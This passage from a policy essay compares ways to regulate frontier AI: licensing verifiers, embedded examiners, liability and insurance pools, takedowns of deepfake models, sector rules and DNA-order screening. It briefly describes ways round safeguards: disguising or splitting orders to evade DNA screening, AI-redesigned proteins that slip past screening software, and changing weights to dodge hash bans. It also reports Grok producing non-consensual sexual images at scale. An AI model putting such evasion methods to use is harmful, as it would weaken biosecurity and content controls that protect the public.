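The bill counts the spending of affiliated companies together, so a developer couldn't avoid its requirements by splitting into subsidiaries. A large developer would have to file a statement of its owners and contacts to train or run a frontier model legally, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did so without filing. This is ordinary registration, since officials have no stated power to reject a complete statement. The bill requires far less information about the models than Hadfield wants.

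In the tier for large developers, an auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised. In the tier for very large developers, a verifier judges whether the company's framework and practices are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which should limit developers' temptation to promise little.

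In effect, the bill licenses the inspectors instead of the models. A private organization that wants to be a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so that the developer couldn't edit the findings first. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Hadfield has long proposed a similar system called "regulatory markets", in which private companies compete to provide oversight that the government supervises.

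This avoids building a large agency from nothing, but the developer still chooses and pays its verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and the grades were far too generous. The bill's threat to revoke licenses helps, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could stay in business for years before anyone found out. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

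The verifier's standard is also loose, because a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a developer that predicted $10 billion in benefits could argue that it had met the standard. Most people would want a much lower risk, particularly if they would suffer the damage and others would get much of the benefit.

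The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. OpenAI is backing the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, wanted to add rules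 on containing models.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks but let states go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling". The two plans have a lot in common, and the argument over state laws may be harder to settle than the one over what developers should do.

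### Examiners inside the company

A developer that files a report every few months can leave out anything it isn't required to include. Bank supervisors deal with this by assigning permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners can read internal records, attend meetings and question employees, and they give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5.

Banks take examiners seriously because they can't do business without the government. A bank needs a charter to operate and federal deposit insurance to attract ordinary depositors, and it relies on the Federal Reserve to move money and to lend to it in a crisis. Supervisors can fine a bank, remove its executives or refuse its mergers. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size of about $1.95 trillion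 in assets. It kept the limit until 2025.

Supervisors can see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review found that its staff had not acted forcefully enough. Nuclear inspectors had a related difficulty at the Davis-Besse plant, where they worked on site but still relied on what the owner told them.

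*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal to Congress, would put federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. It carries no names, but it may be the plan of Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. It includes a role for the national laboratories, which she also supports. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she released a framework for catastrophic AI risks.

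Under the proposal, federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would then have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while a model was still in development. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or what a chatbot may say.

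The scale borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds. Nobody can measure a model's danger that way, so the agencies would have to rely on the same imperfect tests a licensing office would use. The proposal also doesn't specify what examiners could do if a company ignored them.

An AI company has no equivalent of deposit insurance. It needs chips, electricity and cloud services, but buys most of these from private businesses. Government contracts are valuable, though a company with millions of other customers could survive without them. Officials seem to have some informal influence. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", even though its framework for testing models is voluntary. A company can't appeal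 against criteria it hasn't seen, and this influence depends on who is in office.

Congress could make AI companies depend on their regulator by law. If businesses could buy only from registered developers, as Hadfield proposes, an examiner's warning could put most of a developer's revenue at risk. The number of examiners needed shouldn't be an obstacle. Assigning 20 to each of ten companies would take 200 people, roughly twice the number of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But the examiners would cost more to hire than those inspectors, and some would hope to work for the companies they examined.

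Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have meanwhile discussed an industry body that would test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modeling one on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokers' self-regulator. That regulator has power over brokers because it can expel them, and federal law generally requires them to be members before they can deal with the public. An AI body that companies were free to leave would be much weaker.

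In September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators credible. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and never receive payment that depends on their findings. Each company would also admit several organizations and let them disclose where they disagree. These conditions are sensible, but as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it whenever it wants.

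### Making the company pay

Liability needs no examiners, since the injured person brings the case. It also gives a company some reason to prevent harms that no rule covers. American families have already sued chatbot companies over the suicides of young people. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360.

Victims often struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. The European Union's new product liability rules address this problem. They apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The rules cover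 death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. They don't cover purely financial losses, or free open-source software developed outside a business.

American courts often protect a contractor from liability if it built military equipment to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that this protection can also shield companies that supply military AI from the consequences of risks they should have foreseen. It proposes that these companies could face penalties if they concealed serious risks or recklessly disregarded warnings.

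### When the company can't pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a small developer has $5 million in assets, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A safeguard that costs $1 million would halve the risk. That would prevent an expected $5 million of harm, so the safeguard is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose at most $5 million, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $25,000, which gives the developer no financial reason to buy it.

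Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it owes. The problem is worst with small groups that publish model weights, though a large enough disaster would bankrupt anyone. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the world trillions of dollars, more than any AI company could pay.

The nuclear industry has a partial solution. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. The owner of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if necessary. They pay it in yearly installments of no more than about $25 million. Leaving out the surcharge,

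*money available = $500 million + (number of reactors × $158 million)*

With 94 reactors, this comes to about $15.4 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether and how to compensate the remaining victims. After a serious enough accident, the owners also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The scheme has never had a severe test. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

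Critics call the limit on nuclear liability a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. But sharing the cost of accidents also gives each plant owner a reason to care how the others behave. After Three Mile Island, owners set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance.

An AI version would have far fewer members. Five developers on the same terms would raise about $1.3 billion, not much more than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic incident. To match the nuclear total, each would have to promise about $3 billion. The largest developers could probably afford that, since they spend much more on compute every year.

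Insurers would also have to set prices without a history of accidents, and some would rather not offer coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. If insurance were mandatory, a developer that couldn't find any would have to stop, so private insurers would in effect be licensing developers.

Someone would also have to check that developers were insured. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do this easily because it won't let a company operate a reactor without proof of insurance. For AI, the law could require cloud companies to ask for an insurance certificate before renting out a very large cluster. This check would apply to a newcomer training a frontier model, but not to a group of six people using 120 chips.

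## Regulating distribution and use

Once the six people with 120 chips publish their model, other people still have to find it and run it. To do serious harm, those people usually also need things such as an audience, customers or laboratory supplies.

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, starting with chipmakers. Regulators can still act at the last three after a model's weights are public: the businesses that build AI into products, the platforms that connect AI to the outside world, and the users. Rules at these stages can target a particular harm, while a rule on chips affects everything people do with them. But regulators would have far more firms and people to watch.

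### Hosts, stores, cloud services and payment firms

| Intermediary | What it can do | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model host, such as Hugging Face | Delete a model | Copies on people's computers and on other sites |
| App store | Remove an app | Copies already on phones, and websites that do the same job |
| Cloud service that runs models | Refuse a model or block a request | The same model on the user's own computer |
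| Payment firm | Cut off card payments | Models that people give away |

Fake sexual images of real people have probably tested these intermediaries more than any other misuse of AI. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without the person's consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the process:

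1. The platform posts clear instructions for requesting a removal.
2. The victim sends a request that identifies the image.
3. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies.
4. If it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it.

Platforms usually look for copies of an image by comparing hashes. An ordinary hash changes if someone crops the image, so many platforms use a type that tolerates small edits. A takedown limits how many people see an image, but it doesn't affect the model that made it, and the user can make another in minutes.

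California also puts pressure on the businesses that keep image generators online. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), a victim or prosecutor can send evidence to any company whose services help a "deepfake pornography service" operate. If the company doesn't cut off the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped the service. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice.

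The California law covers only services whose "primary purpose" is making such images. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps presented as harmless fun and found that 109 could make fake nudes. The law also applies to people who both create and disclose an image, so it doesn't cover someone who makes one and never shares it.

### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

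Civitai is a popular website for sharing models that generate images. Many of these models are small add-ons that enable a general model to draw a particular person, and training one takes only a few photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80 percent of Civitai's "celebrity" models were add-ons of this kind. The deepfake models it studied overwhelmingly targeted women.

Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it banned AI models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. Users had already begun saving copies, and Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed anything. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's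 rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025).

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured how such models spread. On eight sites, they found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that the sites' policies prohibit or restrict, including ordinary pornography and copyrighted characters. One of the sites, CivArchive, keeps links to models from elsewhere. Of its 8,318 models in the sample, 997 had been removed from Civitai but could still be downloaded.

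CivArchive stores many of its files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 424 accounts. About 80 percent of the collections holding them had a blank description or none, so moderators searching by keyword would probably miss them. Hosts could catch more by sharing hashes of banned files, but an uploader can get a new hash by changing a single number in the weights.

Although the models moved easily, Kamachee and colleagues argue that the ban still had an effect, because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill who may give up if the tools are hard to find. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They have more direct evidence about measures taken by developers. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2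 of its Stable Diffusion model, and Civitai had only 186 sexual variants of that version, compared with 37,075 of version 1. Much of that gap could be because fewer people used version 2. But version 2 also had only 0.20 sexual variants for every non-sexual variant, compared with 0.49 for version 1, which suggests that filtering helped.

### Stores, operators and payments

App stores review every app but still miss many that "nudify" people by removing their clothes in photos. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* listed 55 on Google's store and 47 on Apple's. Google then removed 31 and Apple 25, according to Android Authority. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that in October its test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download 135 such apps. Apps that the stores later removed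 kept working on the test phones.

Some developers get nudify apps through review by hiding the feature or adding it afterward. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that look like innocent tools until someone installs them. The stores also rely on self-certification, setting age ratings from developers' own descriptions. Apple and Google could catch more of these apps if they tried harder. The Tech Transparency Project, a small watchdog group with far fewer staff, found its 135 by searching for 14 phrases and testing the first 15 results for each.

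Officials can also pursue whoever runs the service. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. California's attorney general ordered xAI in January 2026 to stop its Grok model from producing sexual images of people without their consent, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Grok made as many as 7,751 sexualized images an hour that month. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cause harm on a huge scale, but it can also stop that harm because it sees every request.

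Someone with a gaming computer can run an image model without a cloud service. The largest open-weight language models are too big for a gaming computer, so most people use them through a cloud service, which can block dangerous requests if it chooses to look for them.

Payment firms have influence over sites that need revenue, and a site can't easily replace them. But their decisions can be broad, and the people affected have no public way to appeal. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models, restricted pornographic models generally, including legal ones, after pressure from payment firms.

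### Regulating AI through the people who use it at work

Regulators already oversee doctors, banks and taxi companies, and can control the AI used in these fields without finding every copy of a model. Curl and Rozenshtein consider this one of the most promising places to regulate AI, because officials can see the tool doing a specific job and set a maximum error rate for it.

US law requires a bank that rejects a loan application to give the applicant specific reasons. The bank can't legally rely on software that can't supply those reasons, so it has to demand explanations from the software company, which may have no dealings with a bank regulator.

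California requires permits for driverless cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. The state didn't have to understand the software in detail to take the cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

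Medical AI gives the clearest example of a full review. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness.

1. The company chose a narrow use. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of an adult with diabetes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.
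2. It set passing scores before the trial. The software had to detect more than 85 percent of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of the others.
3. It tested 900 patients at 10 clinics and compared the software's answers with those of expert readers. By the FDA's figures, the software detected 87.4 percent of cases and correctly cleared 89.5 percent of the other patients.
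4. In January 2018 it applied through the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of device that have no equivalent on the market.
5. The FDA authorized the system that April, with conditions on testing, labeling and training. Clinics send patients who test positive to an eye specialist and retest the others in a year.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The software would find about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also flag about 95 healthy people, so slightly more than half of those flagged would be healthy. That is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to a specialist appointment. The FDA could make this judgment because the software does one job and experts can check its answers.

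A doctor who used unauthorized software would risk a malpractice suit, and an insurer might refuse to pay. Patients at home face neither risk. They can show a general chatbot a photograph of an eye, and the FDA may be unable to regulate that use, because its authority depends largely on what the developer says the product is for. Curl and Rozenshtein point to a similar problem with chatbots that answer both medical and insurance questions, which might fall under two regulators with conflicting rules or under neither.

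Many rules also require a person to approve the AI's decision. This helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to disagree. Otherwise the reviewer may approve whatever the software recommends.

Sector rules work well against wrong diagnoses, unfair loan decisions and unsafe vehicles. They don't deter swindlers or terrorists, who don't need a professional license and so can't be threatened with losing one.

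### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A model can explain how to make a virus, but someone who wants to build one still needs the genetic material. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it from a typed sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. A company that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. It checks the customer's identity, institution and delivery address.
2. Its software compares each stretch of the sequence with the genes of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
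3. The software also works out which protein the DNA would produce and compares that. This matters because many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. A protein with 100 building blocks has, very roughly, 3¹⁰⁰ possible spellings.
4. If the sequence matches something dangerous more closely than a harmless relative, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer for proof of a legitimate project.
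5. The company ships the DNA or refuses the order. It may also report the customer to the authorities.

This check works no matter which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. It is one of the few controls that could stop someone who secretly runs an open-weight model at home.

Screening in the United States has mostly been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen and say they account for about 80 percent of the market. In 2024 the White House told laboratories with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. That policy didn't cover private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require suppliers to screen. The European Commission had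 proposed similar duties in December 2025. Koonin notes that leading AI executives have signed an open letter calling for stricter rules on DNA without mentioning whether biosecurity rules should apply to AI companies.

Voluntary screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that they had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, using simple tricks to disguise them. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the pieces. A customer can also split a dangerous sequence among several companies, so that none of them sees enough to recognize it. Checking shorter pieces makes this harder but produces more false alarms. Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA, so a law would also have to cover the makers of those machines.

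Koonin warns that AI could weaken screening by designing dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this by using AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants. Screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the variants, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

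Requiring every supplier to screen seems less burdensome than licensing AI models, since most suppliers already have the software and the rule wouldn't restrict AI research. But it wouldn't stop someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory, extracts a poison from a plant or makes a chemical weapon.

### Preparing society for misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing partly because AI spreads so easily. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should instead concentrate on resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whichever model causes it.

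Phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords, illustrates the case for regulating distribution and use. When a user asks a model to draft a persuasive email, the request often doesn't reveal whether the user is a salesperson or a criminal. An email provider has better evidence, because it can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where the links lead. Its filter also works on emails from models that no regulator knows about.

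Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting powerful models to a few companies could leave society fragile, because defenders would have fewer tools and people might neglect other precautions until a model leaked. Curl and Rozenshtein also recommend strengthening defenses where possible, but acknowledge that there is no adequate defense against nuclear weapons and that governments have to restrict them.

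The case for resilience is strongest in software, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

With early access to a new model, the makers of operating systems, browsers and other important software can search their own code for flaws before the public gets the model, write fixes and send them to customers. They then have a few months before open-weight models catch up.

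But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of England's public hospital trusts, because many computers still lacked the update. Early access therefore has to come with help for hospitals, small utilities and others with few technical staff.

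Defenses against a new disease take much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorize a fully tested vaccine that December. An international program aims to cut the time to 100 days. If infections kept doubling every five days, an outbreak would grow from 10 cases to about 10 million in that time. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would help from the first day, but only if governments had paid for them years earlier.

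The most convincing reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a delay of several months before a dangerous biological model becomes public is too short to prepare hospitals and buildings, so relying on resilience alone would leave people exposed. This is a reason to restrict the model's release and build the defenses in the meantime, since the restriction won't last.

Resilience also offers little to someone whose classmate makes a fake nude of her at home. She can't install a fix, and other students may save the picture before any platform removes it. The police can charge the classmate if he publishes it, but they have to learn about it first, usually from the victim.
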